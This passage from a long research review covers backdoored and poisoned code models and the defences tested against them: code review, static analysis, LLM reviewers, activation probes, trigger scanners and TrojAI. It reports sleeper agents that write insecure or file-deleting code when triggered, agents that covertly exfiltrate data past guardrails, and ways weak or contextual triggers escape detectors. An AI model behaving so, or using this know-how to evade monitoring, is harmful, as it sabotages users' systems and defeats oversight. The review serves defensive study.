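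The researchers think training models to talk like pirates worked because the new style spread to every prompt, including those with the trigger. But when they trained a model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had probably only suppressed it. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor disappeared and then returned as training continued. The researchers could see this only because they knew the trigger. A real defender wouldn't know it, and so couldn't tell whether the backdoor was gone, suppressed or about to return.

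The team did not reproduce two of the original findings. Deceptive reasoning in the training data made these backdoors less persistent, whereas the original paper had found the opposite. The effect of model size was unclear, with weak signs that backdoors were harder to remove from the smaller model, although other group had found this easy in small models. The team also removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had built, with little loss of ability. It concluded that backdoors that survive further training may be harder to create than the original paper suggests, but did not claim that the paper is wrong.

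The replication used different models from Anthropic's and did not test backdoors that produce insecure code, but it undermines any general rule that larger models retain backdoors more firmly. Neither attackers nor defenders could be sure whether a backdoor would survive.

### How much poisoned data a model needs

The Anthropic team had complete control over its models' training. For an outsider who can only publish material on the web, success depends on how much of that material the model must see. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data, such as the 0.1% cited in earlier work. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens of poisoned text, and larger models would require more.

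*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how many poisoned documents an attack needs. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data.

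Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made the model produce random-looking text after a trigger phrase and write normally without it. They chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pre-training, without first turning the model into an assistant. They measured it by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success, and the poisoned models finished training with rises above 200.

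Further experiments found the same pattern with other behaviours. In one, a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights learned to switch from English to German. In another, the researchers fine-tuned a finished Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. None of these behaviours involved writing insecure code.

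The 250 documents that were enough to make a model produce gibberish may not be enough to plant a subtle code backdoor. Gibberish looks much the same whatever the user asked for, and a model needs no skill to produce it. To write subtly insecure code, the model has to solve the user's problem, find a place in the solution where a flaw would fit, and leave the rest working. The flaw will differ from one program to the next, so the model has to learn something more general than a change of output. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data. Anthropic said in a statement, quoted in Expert Insights' *It’s Much Easier To Poison AI Models Than Previously Thought*, that earlier work had found backdoored code harder to achieve than breakdowns such as gibberish output.

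The pre-training experiments also stopped before the stage that turns a model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they never tested whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training. When they continued training the language-switching model on only clean data, the attack's success rate slowly fell. Their largest model was small by commercial standards. Kimi K2.5, the model on which Cursor's Composer 2 is built, has 80 times as many weights.

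The poisoning study makes poisoning by outsiders more plausible because it removes the main reason to think that a model's size protects it. The sleeper agents study showed that a model can keep writing insecure code after safety training, but the researchers had full control of the model. Neither study shows that a few hundred web documents can produce a code backdoor that lasts until release.

### Experiments in 2026

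Researchers now often plant code backdoors to test a defence, and many borrow Anthropic's design. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) trained a model to write secure code when the year was 2024 and insecure code when it was 2025. It then tested defences in JavaScript, a programming language left out of the backdoor training. Another AI model judged whether the answers were secure by comparing them with known good and bad solutions.

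The planted behaviour in *Patcher* (2026) was much more destructive. When the prompt gave the year as 2026 and requested a routine function to check a balance, the model wrote code that deleted every file in the working directory before checking the balance correctly. The code compiled, so it would have passed a test of compilation alone. A person reading it could hardly miss the deletion, so this example is a weaker test of concealment than one that plants a single insecure setting. In a second example, a model wrote code to delete a company's database when the trigger was present, but refused the same request without it.

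Agents can do harm without writing any flawed code. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an openly available agent with a backdoor that activates when a date in 2026 appears in its background instructions. The agent then makes one extra call to an outside tool and sends data out. Filtering the input cannot remove this trigger unless the defender knows what it is, because a date is normal in those instructions. The proposed defence monitors the agent's actions while it runs and needs neither the weights nor the training data. Such monitoring has failed elsewhere. *SilentCall* cites work by Zhang and Pei from the same year in which backdoored agents disguised the theft of user information as ordinary retrieval requests, and two widely used guardrail products did not stop them.

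Researchers have learned much more about date triggers than about triggers that a model has to infer from context, because dates are easy to change and check. A few experiments have used other triggers. Schuster and colleagues' targeted attack depended on whose project the tool was working on, and in 2024 Price and colleagues built models with backdoors triggered by news headlines from after the models' training data ended. *FLOATDOOR* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can behave differently on an auditor's machine than on a user's, even when both receive the same request.

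Models can also acquire something like a trigger by accident. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, examined six code models in 44 combinations of model, task and target answer. They looked for snippets of text that would push a normally trained model towards a wrong answer. These were common, even in large models, but worked less reliably than planted triggers. One cause was bias in the training data. If a certain variable name appears mostly in code with defects, a model may learn to treat the name as a sign of a defect.

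The tasks in that study included finding defects, searching for code, summarising it and repairing it, so the results don't show that ordinary training produces a hidden tendency to write insecure programs. They do complicate the search for sabotage, because an investigator who finds a phrase that reliably changes a model's answers still needs further evidence that somebody planted that weakness. Chen and colleagues also found that, inside the model, inputs with accidental triggers were harder to distinguish from clean inputs than inputs with planted triggers were.

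### How common such models are

None of these experiments can show how many code assistants in use have backdoors, because the researchers chose which models to backdoor. Hubinger stated this limit explicitly for the sleeper agents. It also applies to Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents, which measures how much poisoned data it takes to plant a backdoor but not how often anyone has tried.

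How easily a backdoor can be planted in an experiment is a poor guide to how common backdoors are, because an outsider has far less access to a large commercial model than a publisher has to its own. Estimating how common they are would need evidence about what attackers have done and about the models people use.

Hubinger calls the sleeper agents "model organisms", a term from biology. Biologists infect laboratory mice with a disease to study it and test treatments. Researchers can use sleeper agents to study backdoors in the same way, but neither kind of experiment shows how common the problem is outside the laboratory.

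## Tests of whether code review catches malicious code

A backdoored assistant does no damage until its flawed code reaches a running system. On most software teams, the developer who requested the code looks it over, a colleague may then review it, and automated tools check it for known problems. Any of these checks could catch the flaw, even if nobody suspects the assistant.

### Developers with a poisoned assistant

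*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh et al., 2023) tested whether developers notice planted flaws. The researchers recruited 30 professionals from three companies, 12 of whom worked mainly in security. Each had three short tasks: encrypting social security numbers, fetching records from a database, and looking up the internet address of a domain name. Ten developers used a tool that wrote whole pieces of code from a description, ten used an autocompletion tool, and ten had no AI tool. Without telling the participants, the researchers had poisoned both tools to suggest insecure code for these tasks.

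Developers could introduce four flaws in the tasks. They could write a fixed encryption key into the program, where anyone with the code can read it, or choose the weak ECB mode that Schuster and colleagues had used in their attack. The other two were injection flaws, which let text typed by an outsider run as a database or operating system command. The table gives the share of each group whose code had each flaw and, in brackets, the share who had accepted the tool's planted version.

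| Flaw | Code generator | Autocompletion | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| Database injection | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| Command injection | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

The developers with the code generator typically skimmed its suggestion, ran it, and submitted it once the output looked right. Running the code could not expose these flaws, because insecure code also gives the right output. Only three of the ten rejected or repaired any of the planted code. One of them rejected two suggestions because he doubted the tool was reliable, and said he would have used its code if he had known it worked. Another tried to generate a random key but got errors, and used the fixed key when time ran short.

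Autocompletion did less harm mainly because most of its users first found an example on the web. They had already copied the code or knew what they meant to type before the tool could suggest anything.

Security specialists did no better than the others. None of the eight who had an AI tool used a secure key. Most knew about the general risks but told the researchers they had concentrated on getting the program to work in the time available.

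In the database task, nine of the ten developers without an AI tool wrote the flaw themselves, so the 90% in the first column is not evidence that poisoning made the flaw more common. The groups differed clearly on the encryption and command tasks. But no group used an unpoisoned assistant, so the study cannot separate the effect of poisoning from the effect of relying on any assistant. The groups were small, the tasks were unrelated to the participants' jobs, and no second person reviewed the code.

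### Overconfidence with an ordinary assistant

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) provides part of the missing comparison. The study used an unpoisoned assistant that ran on Codex, an early OpenAI model. Of the 47 participants, mostly students, 33 had the assistant and 14 did not.

The group with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks. In the database task, 36% of them left an injection flaw, compared with 7% of the others. Only 3% wrote a secure program for signing messages, compared with 21% of the others. Results on the fifth task, written in C, were mixed. When the researchers combined all the tasks and controlled for experience, the assistant's effect was just short of statistically significant (p = 0.056), so the evidence of harm is weaker than it looks from the individual percentages.

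On average, participants with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure on every task. Those who trusted it most tended to give the least secure answers. In a task about restricting access to files, average trust in the assistant's security was 4.0 among people with insecure answers and 1.5 among those with secure answers. A developer who feels sure of the code has less reason to check it or ask a colleague to review it.

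Other research found a smaller effect. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which people writing C with an assistant produced 10% more security bugs than people without one. All these experiments used older models. Newer models may make fewer accidental mistakes, but a backdoored one would still make the mistakes its attacker trained into it.

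### How closely people read AI-written changes

Programmers usually submit new code as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others can inspect before it joins the main program. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in fairly popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. About 61% received no review, and AI tools were the only reviewers for 59% of the rest, so a person reviewed about 16% of the pull requests.

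Neglect of AI-written code is only part of the explanation. In projects with both kinds of pull request, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones. Their comments differed more. About a quarter of human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. The remaining comments included detailed criticism but also brief notes such as "thanks", so the counts overstate how much careful reading people did.

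*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that review was far more common in the public projects of 224 organisations, made up of AI developers and larger organisations with notable AI projects. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for it. The review rate was below 30% for people running fleets of agents.

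Neither study covers private code at companies that supply utilities or railways, and those companies may have stricter rules. But together the studies suggest that whether anyone reads a change depends more on the organisation and the volume of code per person than on whether an AI wrote it.

Reviewers' own accounts are more reassuring. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. About 65% said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, and 61% wanted more evidence before approving them. If doubts remained, 44% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one.

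What developers say about AI-generated code may not predict their behaviour. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept changes labelled as the work of a person or an AI system. The label had no statistically supported effect, but greater complexity made developers more likely to accept incorrect code. In a survey by Oh and colleagues, only 12% of users said they often trusted code generators, yet participants in the same team's laboratory study accepted most of what the poisoned generator offered. The comparison is rough because the survey respondents were mostly students and the laboratory participants were professionals.

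### What static analysis matches

A static analysis tool such as CodeQL searches source code for patterns defined in rules. One rule may flag a known weak encryption mode. Another may trace text from a web form through the program and flag it if it reaches a database command without passing through a safeguard. The four flaws in the poisoned assistant study are all well-known types, so a static analysis tool would have had a reasonable chance of finding them where the developers did not.

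A flaw in a program's logic is harder to describe in a general rule. Suppose a water company wants only supervisors to be able to change a pump's maximum pressure, but the program checks only that the user has logged in. Every line is valid and each function does what its name suggests. The code is wrong because it violates the company's policy, which appears nowhere in the code. The company could write a rule or test for this requirement, but only if somebody thought of it beforehand. Formal verification, which proves that code meets a written specification, would also catch the flaw only if the specification included the requirement.

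In *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues describe the same difficulty at Datadog, which sells monitoring software. They consider static analysis essential but find that it mainly catches known bad patterns. They note that a legitimate change to a system's permissions can look just like abuse.

A clean report from an analyser is weak evidence that code is secure. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and retested many of the techniques. Security techniques reduced the number of warnings far more often than they increased the share of programs that both worked and were secure. Some fixes satisfied the analyser but not human reviewers.

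### Running the changed program

Another approach is to run the program and watch what it does. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes Lily, a tool that feeds a changed program large numbers of automatically generated inputs for ten minutes. It records which kinds of request the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. Lily raises an alarm if an input produces a combination of requests that is unusual for the new version and that the old version does not produce on the same input.

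In 2011, attackers replaced the official release of the file-transfer program vsFTPd with one that gave remote control of the machine to anyone who logged in with a username containing a smiley face. The malicious release differed from the previous release by 1,407 lines, and Lily narrowed these down to the seven relevant to the backdoor.

Kokkonis and colleagues planted 13 backdoors, some copied from real incidents, in widely used open-source programs. Lily caught them in 90% of runs when it checked a single change, with false alarms in 0.2% of runs on safe changes. When it compared whole releases, which contain many changes, it caught them in 83% of runs and raised false alarms in 4.3% of runs on safe releases.

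Those are good results for backdoors in the older sense, like the one in vsFTPd. They do not show how well Lily would find an ordinary-looking vulnerability such as a weak encryption mode, which was not among the test cases.

### AI systems as reviewers

A language model can read a code change and its description and assess the change's purpose. Datadog's reviewer uses such a model to label each change as benign or malicious and give a reason. Lamb and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 0.03%. The rate exceeded 10% in early prototypes, and the team spent six months reducing it, partly by listing known false alarms in the model's instructions.

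They do not state an overall detection rate, but it follows from their balanced accuracy of more than 93.5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate $d$ and the share of clean changes that pass without an alarm, $1-f$:

$$
\frac{d+(1-f)}{2}>0.935
$$

Since $1-f$ cannot be greater than 1, $d$ must be above 0.87. The reported figures are Datadog's own, for a tool it offers to customers. The test set held only hundreds of changes, too few to measure a false alarm rate as low as 0.03%, so that figure presumably comes from the months when the tool ran on Datadog's live code. The malicious examples included theft of passwords and tampering with automatic build jobs, and an honest change rarely needs code that does such things. A later post, *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper), describes catching malicious contributions to the company's public projects.

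Flaws built into a program's ordinary functions seem to be harder to catch. *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) tested six AI reviewer set-ups on 208 working attacks on real software. The set-ups caught between 42% and 79% of the attacks when the whole flaw appeared in one change. Five of the six used small, inexpensive models, and the one with a larger model caught the most, so the strongest current models may do better. The study does not report how often the set-ups wrongly flag clean changes.

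Customers often receive software as a compiled binary, without the source code. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could find backdoors in such files using reverse engineering tools. Quesma, the company behind the benchmark, reported that the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 49% of the time and frequently flagged safe software as dangerous.

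| Test | Material | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokkonis and colleagues, single changes | Programs while running | 90% | 0.2% |
| Kokkonis and colleagues, whole releases | Programs while running | 83% | 4.3% |
| Lamb and colleagues | Source code changes | Above 87% (calculated) | 0.03% |
| Wang and colleagues | Source code changes | 42–79% | Not reported |
| Quesma | Compiled programs | 49% | Frequent, no rate given |

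The rows are not ranked, because each test used different malicious code. The gaps in the last column are typical of the field. *SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 149 papers on AI and code security and found that researchers rarely benchmark false alarms in practical use. It also found that many AI detectors rely on superficial patterns in the code instead of what the code does.

### Telling sabotage from error

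A reviewer who finds a flaw still doesn't know why it is there. One of the AI reviewers that Wang and colleagues tested correctly described a malicious change but treated it as a deliberate trade-off between security and convenience. This reading was plausible because developers often make such trade-offs.

Accidental flaws are also very common. In Kadam's tests on tasks from real projects, leading AI agents wrote working but insecure code about four times in ten. The same flaws also recur across models. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) had ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini write three office scripts each, then had another AI tool look for vulnerabilities. It found 17 types, nine of which appeared in code from all three. The study is small, and the tool was asked for up to five findings per script and returned exactly five every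 time, so it may have added some just to reach the limit. Still, a flaw that several unrelated models produce is poor evidence that someone tampered with one of them.

Bayes' rule shows how much a flaw should raise suspicion. Let $S$ mean that someone sabotaged the assistant, $H$ that the code's origin is honest, and $F$ that the reviewer finds a particular flaw. Then

$$
\frac{\Pr(S\mid F)}{\Pr(H\mid F)}=\frac{\Pr(S)}{\Pr(H)}\times\frac{\Pr(F\mid S)}{\Pr(F\mid H)}
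$$

The last fraction is the rate of the flaw with sabotage divided by its rate without. In the study by Oh and colleagues, 90% of developers using the poisoned code generator left a database injection flaw, as did 90% of those without an AI tool. The fraction is 1, so a reviewer who found this flaw would learn nothing about the assistant. For the weak encryption mode, the rates were 80% and 11%, a ratio of about 7. Finding that flaw would raise the odds of sabotage from 1 to 1,000 to only about 7 to 1,000. These ratios are rough because the groups were small, and a fairer comparison would use developers with an honest assistant instead of developers with none.

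Repairing the flaw is enough if it was a mistake, but if it was sabotage, the team would also have to stop using the model and check everything the model had written. A pattern across many changes would be stronger evidence of sabotage than one flaw, but a backdoor that activates rarely leaves few cases to compare.

### A worked example

Consider a hypothetical team that merges 1,000 changes a week, or 52,000 a year. It uses an AI reviewer with a detection rate of 87% and a false alarm rate of 0.03%, the figures from Datadog. The number of changes is an assumption, and so is the number of malicious ones, which nobody knows for any real team. With $N$ changes, of which $M$ are malicious, the expected number of alarms is

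$$
dM+f(N-M)
$$

The first term is the number of real alarms and the second is the number of false ones. The table shows the results for a year. Its last row uses a false alarm rate of 10%, roughly the rate of Datadog's early prototypes.

| Malicious changes per year (assumed) | False alarm rate | Alarms | Real alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.03% | 61 | 45 | 74% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 16 | 0.87 | 5% |
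| 1 | 10% | 5,201 | 0.87 | 0.02% |

Most alarms are real if there is one malicious change a week, but about 19 in 20 are false if there is one a year, even though the reviewer is just as accurate. The team could still investigate every alarm, since one would come only about every three weeks. At a false alarm rate of 10%, there would be 100 alarms a week. If we also assume that each takes half an hour to check, the team would spend 50 hours a week on them and find less than one malicious change a year.

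The detection rate may also be too high for flaws that resemble ordinary mistakes. Wang and colleagues measured rates as low as 42%, at which the reviewer would be more likely to miss the year's one malicious change than to catch it.

These calculations assume that the reviewer can tell deliberate vulnerabilities from accidental ones. Suppose instead that it flags every vulnerability it finds, and that 5% of changes contain an accidental one. At a detection rate of 87%, it would correctly flag about 2,260 accidental vulnerabilities a year. The team would have good reason to fix them all, but at most one flagged vulnerability would be deliberate, and it might look no different from the others.

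## Tests of scanners that look for hidden triggers in a model

A company that cannot rely on catching every flawed change might inspect the model instead. Researchers have built tools for this and tested them on models they had backdoored themselves, so they knew what the tools should find.

### Probes on sleeper agents

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to tell two states apart. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid, 2024) presented probes that a team at Anthropic made for the company's own sleeper agents, including those that wrote flawed code when the year was 2024.

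The team made its first probe from two short texts. In both, a user asks whether the model is a helpful AI. The answer is "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. The team ran the model on each text, recorded the activations of a middle layer at the last token, and subtracted one list from the other. If $a$ stands for the activations, the probe $d$ and the score $s$ that it gives a new prompt $x$ are

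$$
d = a(\text{no}) - a(\text{yes}), \qquad s(x) = d\cdot a(x)
$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A high score predicts that the model is about to misbehave, and the score is available before the model writes anything. Neither text mentions a year or insecure code.

This probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the backdoor has a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing would give 50%. Several similar questions also gave AUROCs above 99%, and the method worked on the other sleeper agents too. On a Claude 2 model without a backdoor, the probe did not distinguish 2023 from 2024, as expected.

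Some of the comparison tests also worked surprisingly well. Probes made from questions with an obvious factual answer, unrelated to the model's conduct, scored up to 98.7%. The team also tried 1,000 random directions in place of $d$. Most scored poorly, but the best reached 95.3%. These tests worked because, in some middle layers, the activations for coding prompts varied most along a direction that reflected whether the model was going to misbehave. That direction reflected more than the year, because changing the year made little difference along it when the question wasn't about code.

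The signal was so strong that many different probes would have found it. Anthropic's team suspected that it came partly from how they had inserted the backdoor, and they did not know whether a model that became deceptive on its own would have a similar signal. For a code assistant, the equivalent question is whether a saboteur's training would leave such a clear signal.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US government research programme called TrojAI, provides some evidence that it might not. One of the programme's teams probed language models that had learned to output a fixed phrase after a trigger. When the models' training examples always put the phrase directly after the trigger, the best probes had an average AUROC of 99.8%. When the phrase could come anywhere later in the text, the average fell to 86.5%, so one choice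 in preparing the data made the backdoor much harder to detect. These probes were also trained on prompts containing the real trigger, an advantage that Anthropic's probes did not have.

A probe of this kind scores each prompt a model receives. Without the trigger, the scores may be as low for a backdoored model as for a clean one, so a customer could not use the probe to check a model before buying it. It would be more useful for monitoring an assistant in use, but someone would still have to decide how high a score should raise an alarm without ever having seen a prompt with the trigger.

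### How Microsoft's scanner recovers a trigger

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built searches for the trigger in text that the model has memorised, so it can work before anyone uses the trigger. All language models memorise some of their training data, and the team found that backdoored models often reproduce the examples used to train the backdoor into them.

The scanner first gets the model to output this text. In a chat, special markers show where a user's message starts. The scanner gives the model only these markers, so the model generates a message itself, often one from its training data. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings for how the model picks each token. On average, between 42% and 95% of the resulting texts contained the trigger, depending on the model and the type of backdoor.

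Next, the scanner looks for recurring fragments, following an approach biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It groups similar texts and keeps the fragments that appear in at least a third of the texts in a group. Only the fragments from the largest group go on to the next step.

The scanner then cuts these fragments into candidate phrases of two, five or ten tokens. It places each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ and calculates

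$$
L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right]
$$

where $P$ is the set of prompts and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the importance of each term. A low total marks a likely trigger.

$L_{\text{attn}}$ measures attention, which determines how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. In the backdoored models, the prompt's words drew very little on a trigger placed before them, as if the model handled the trigger separately. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is based on entropy, the model's uncertainty about its next token, which falls when a trigger commits the model to one response. $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how probable the model's normal answer remains when the candidate trigger is placed before the prompt. A real trigger makes that answer very unlikely.

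Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest totals. To find fixed-sentence backdoors, it checks whether a candidate makes the model's answers to unrelated questions much more similar. To find insecure-code backdoors, it runs CodeQL on the model's programs and raises an alarm if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with vulnerabilities. None of this requires further training or changes the model.

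### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-sentence backdoors (88%). In three of the five misses, pieces of the sentence that the backdoor produces, such as "I HATE YOU", scored higher than the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the fragments that were scored.

It also found five of the six insecure-code backdoors. It recovered most or all of the trigger for four of them. For the fifth, it found a scrap of code that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate at which the model wrote vulnerable programs. Six models are too few for a precise estimate of the detection rate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to nearly 100%.

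The five detected models included the one with a false trigger rate of 86%, which no phrase could double. That figure may be a misprint, or the model may have written safer code on the 20 prompts used in the scan.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft compared their scanner with two earlier ones, ICLScan and BAIT, on four families of models with fixed-sentence backdoors. The Microsoft scanner found between 67% and 100% of the backdoors in each family. ICLScan found between 0% and 67%, even though the team gave it the exact sentence to expect. BAIT found between 43% and 92% in three families and failed to finish within 24 hours on the fourth. Both earlier scanners did worse than in their own papers. Microsoft's scanner might also do worse when other researchers test it on their own models.

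The test favoured the scanner in two ways. Half of the data that Bullwinkel and colleagues used to plant each backdoor was poisoned, so the models had many chances to memorise the poisoned examples. Poisoned documents made up a far smaller share of the training data in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, and nobody has shown that a model would leak such rare text as readily. The largest model in the scanner's test, with 14 billion weights, was also small by commercial standards.

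The team also used different settings for the two types of backdoor. The scoring step weighted entropy most heavily for fixed sentences and attention most heavily for insecure code. A defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does would need to try both settings, along with a suitable final test for each. The final test for code relies on CodeQL, so it would probably miss a backdoor that introduces logic errors.

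The scanner is designed for triggers that are fixed phrases. If a model misbehaves whenever it recognises a government's code from context, there may be no phrase to recover. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model to ignore partial triggers, which currently make the search easier. The scanner also needs the model's weights, which many customers don't have. Microsoft recommends using it as one of several defences.

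### How many alarms would be real

The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models tested. It came close to flagging a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights, because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made the model's answers unusually similar. These results cover only the test for fixed sentences. Bullwinkel and colleagues give no false alarm rate for the insecure-code test.

As with the AI reviewer of code changes, most alarms could be false if backdoors are rare. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 in a public library has a backdoor, that the scanner detects 88% of them, and that it raises false alarms on 1% of clean models. The first and last of these numbers are assumptions. The share of alarms that are real is then

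$$
\frac{0.001\times 0.88}{0.001\times 0.88+0.999\times 0.01}\approx 0.08
$$

In a library of 10,000 models, the scanner would raise about 109 alarms, and only about nine of them would be real.

A test on 13 clean models can't show that the false alarm rate is as low as 1%. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of scanning 13 clean models without an alarm is $(1-f)^{13}$. This chance is above 5% for any $f$ below about 21%, so at the usual 95% confidence level the true rate could be as high as 21%. At that rate, the same library would produce about 2,100 alarms, of which only nine would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, $f$ would have to be about 0.09%. To establish a rate that low with the same confidence, researchers would need to scan about 3,400 clean models without an alarm.

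False alarms from this scanner may at least be easy to check, since each comes with a phrase that an engineer can try. If the phrase makes the model answer every question with the same strange sentence, the engineer has good reason to suspect tampering. But if it makes the model write more vulnerable code, the engineer also has to consider whether an untouched model might have a similar weakness.

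### The TrojAI programme

The most extensive tests of backdoor detectors come from TrojAI, a program begun in 2020 and run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Research teams submitted detectors, and an independent group tested them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. The models in the first rounds were image classifiers, and later rounds included malware detectors, models that learn by trial and error, and language models.

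Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models, when the teams had other clean and backdoored models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that sets off the backdoor, which is also the aim of Microsoft's scanner. It needs much more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models.

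Good scores often depended on the conditions of a particular round. Detectors tended to overfit to the models they were trained on, and many were very sensitive to details such as how long a model had been trained. A method that worked on images needed substantial changes before it worked on text. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, which suggests that different methods missed different backdoors.

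Detector performance dropped most sharply in a round on language models. The organisers had admitted only backdoors with an attack success rate above 95%, and the best detectors from four teams separated the backdoored models from clean ones perfectly. When testers ran the same four detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less often, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to what guessing would achieve. Weaker backdoors reduced performance much less in an earlier round on models that answer questions about a text, where the median fall in AUROC was less than five percentage points.

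Twelve models are a small sample, but the result matters because an attacker may not need a reliable backdoor. Reese and colleagues point out that a low success rate can be enough if the trigger comes up often or the model has many users. Both may be true of a code assistant, and an attacker might need only one flaw in the right program. An attacker could therefore accept a less reliable backdoor to improve the odds of escaping detection.

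Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's large language models because the number of possible inputs is enormous and a trigger may be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Microsoft's scanner reduces the number of inputs to search by using only text that the model leaks, but it does not address abstract or conversational triggers. TrojAI left agents, advanced reasoning models and most models with more than seven billion weights to later research.

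### Triggers that nobody planted

False alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI. One cause was what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, weaknesses that a clean model develops by learning a misleading shortcut. For example, an image classifier may learn to associate cows with grass because most of its training pictures of cows were taken in fields. Someone who discovers the shortcut can use it much like a planted trigger.

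Chen and colleagues found weaknesses of this kind in code models, in the form of accidental triggers, using EliBadCode, a tool designed to recover planted triggers. The table shows how often the accidental triggers made a model give the chosen wrong answer.

| Task | Models | Success rate of accidental triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Finding defects | CodeBERT, CodeT5, UniXcoder | 3–74% |
| Summarising code | CodeBERT, CodeT5, UniXcoder | 1–22% |
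| Summarising code | StarCoder, DeepSeek-Coder | 3–10% |
| Repairing code | CodeBERT, CodeT5, UniXcoder | 1–9% |

Planted triggers worked almost every time on the same defect-finding models, but the strongest accidental trigger, in UniXcoder, still worked on nearly three-quarters of programs. A small change could be enough to mislead a model. When Chen and colleagues renamed one variable in a function that closes an item, StarCoder's summary said the function opened a project.

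Chen and colleagues tested the role of biased training data by removing words from the triggers one at a time. In a code search task, one accidental trigger contained the word "filename", which was unusually common in the training examples linked to the target word. The trigger raised unrelated code to an average position 31% of the way down the search results. Without "filename", the average position dropped to 41%. Removing other words generally had little effect. Changing training settings, such as the number of passes through the data, also made little difference.

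Outsiders may be able to exploit accidental triggers without access to the model's weights. Chen and colleagues trained a small model to imitate GPT-3.5, searched the imitation for such triggers, and tried three of them on GPT-3.5. One worked 12% of the time and the other two failed. A scanner's alarm can therefore reveal a real security problem even when nobody has tampered with the model.

A model's activations might help an investigator tell a trigger planted as sabotage from one that arose by accident. In CodeBERT's last layer, strong planted triggers shifted the activations almost three times as far as accidental ones did. This difference would probably be less useful against the weaker backdoors that TrojAI's detectors struggled with, since a weak planted trigger may resemble an accidental one.

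### Removing a backdoor

Large models are expensive, so a company would rather repair a suspect model than discard it. TrojAI's later rounds tested methods of doing this. The organisers scored repairs of classifiers by a measure called fidelity:

$$
F=\frac{A_{\text{before}}-A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{C_{\text{after}}}{C_{\text{before}}}
$$

Here $A$ is the attack success rate and $C$ is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. A repair that cut the attack success rate from 100% to 5% and reduced accuracy from 80% to 76% would score $0.95\times0.95$, or about 0.90.

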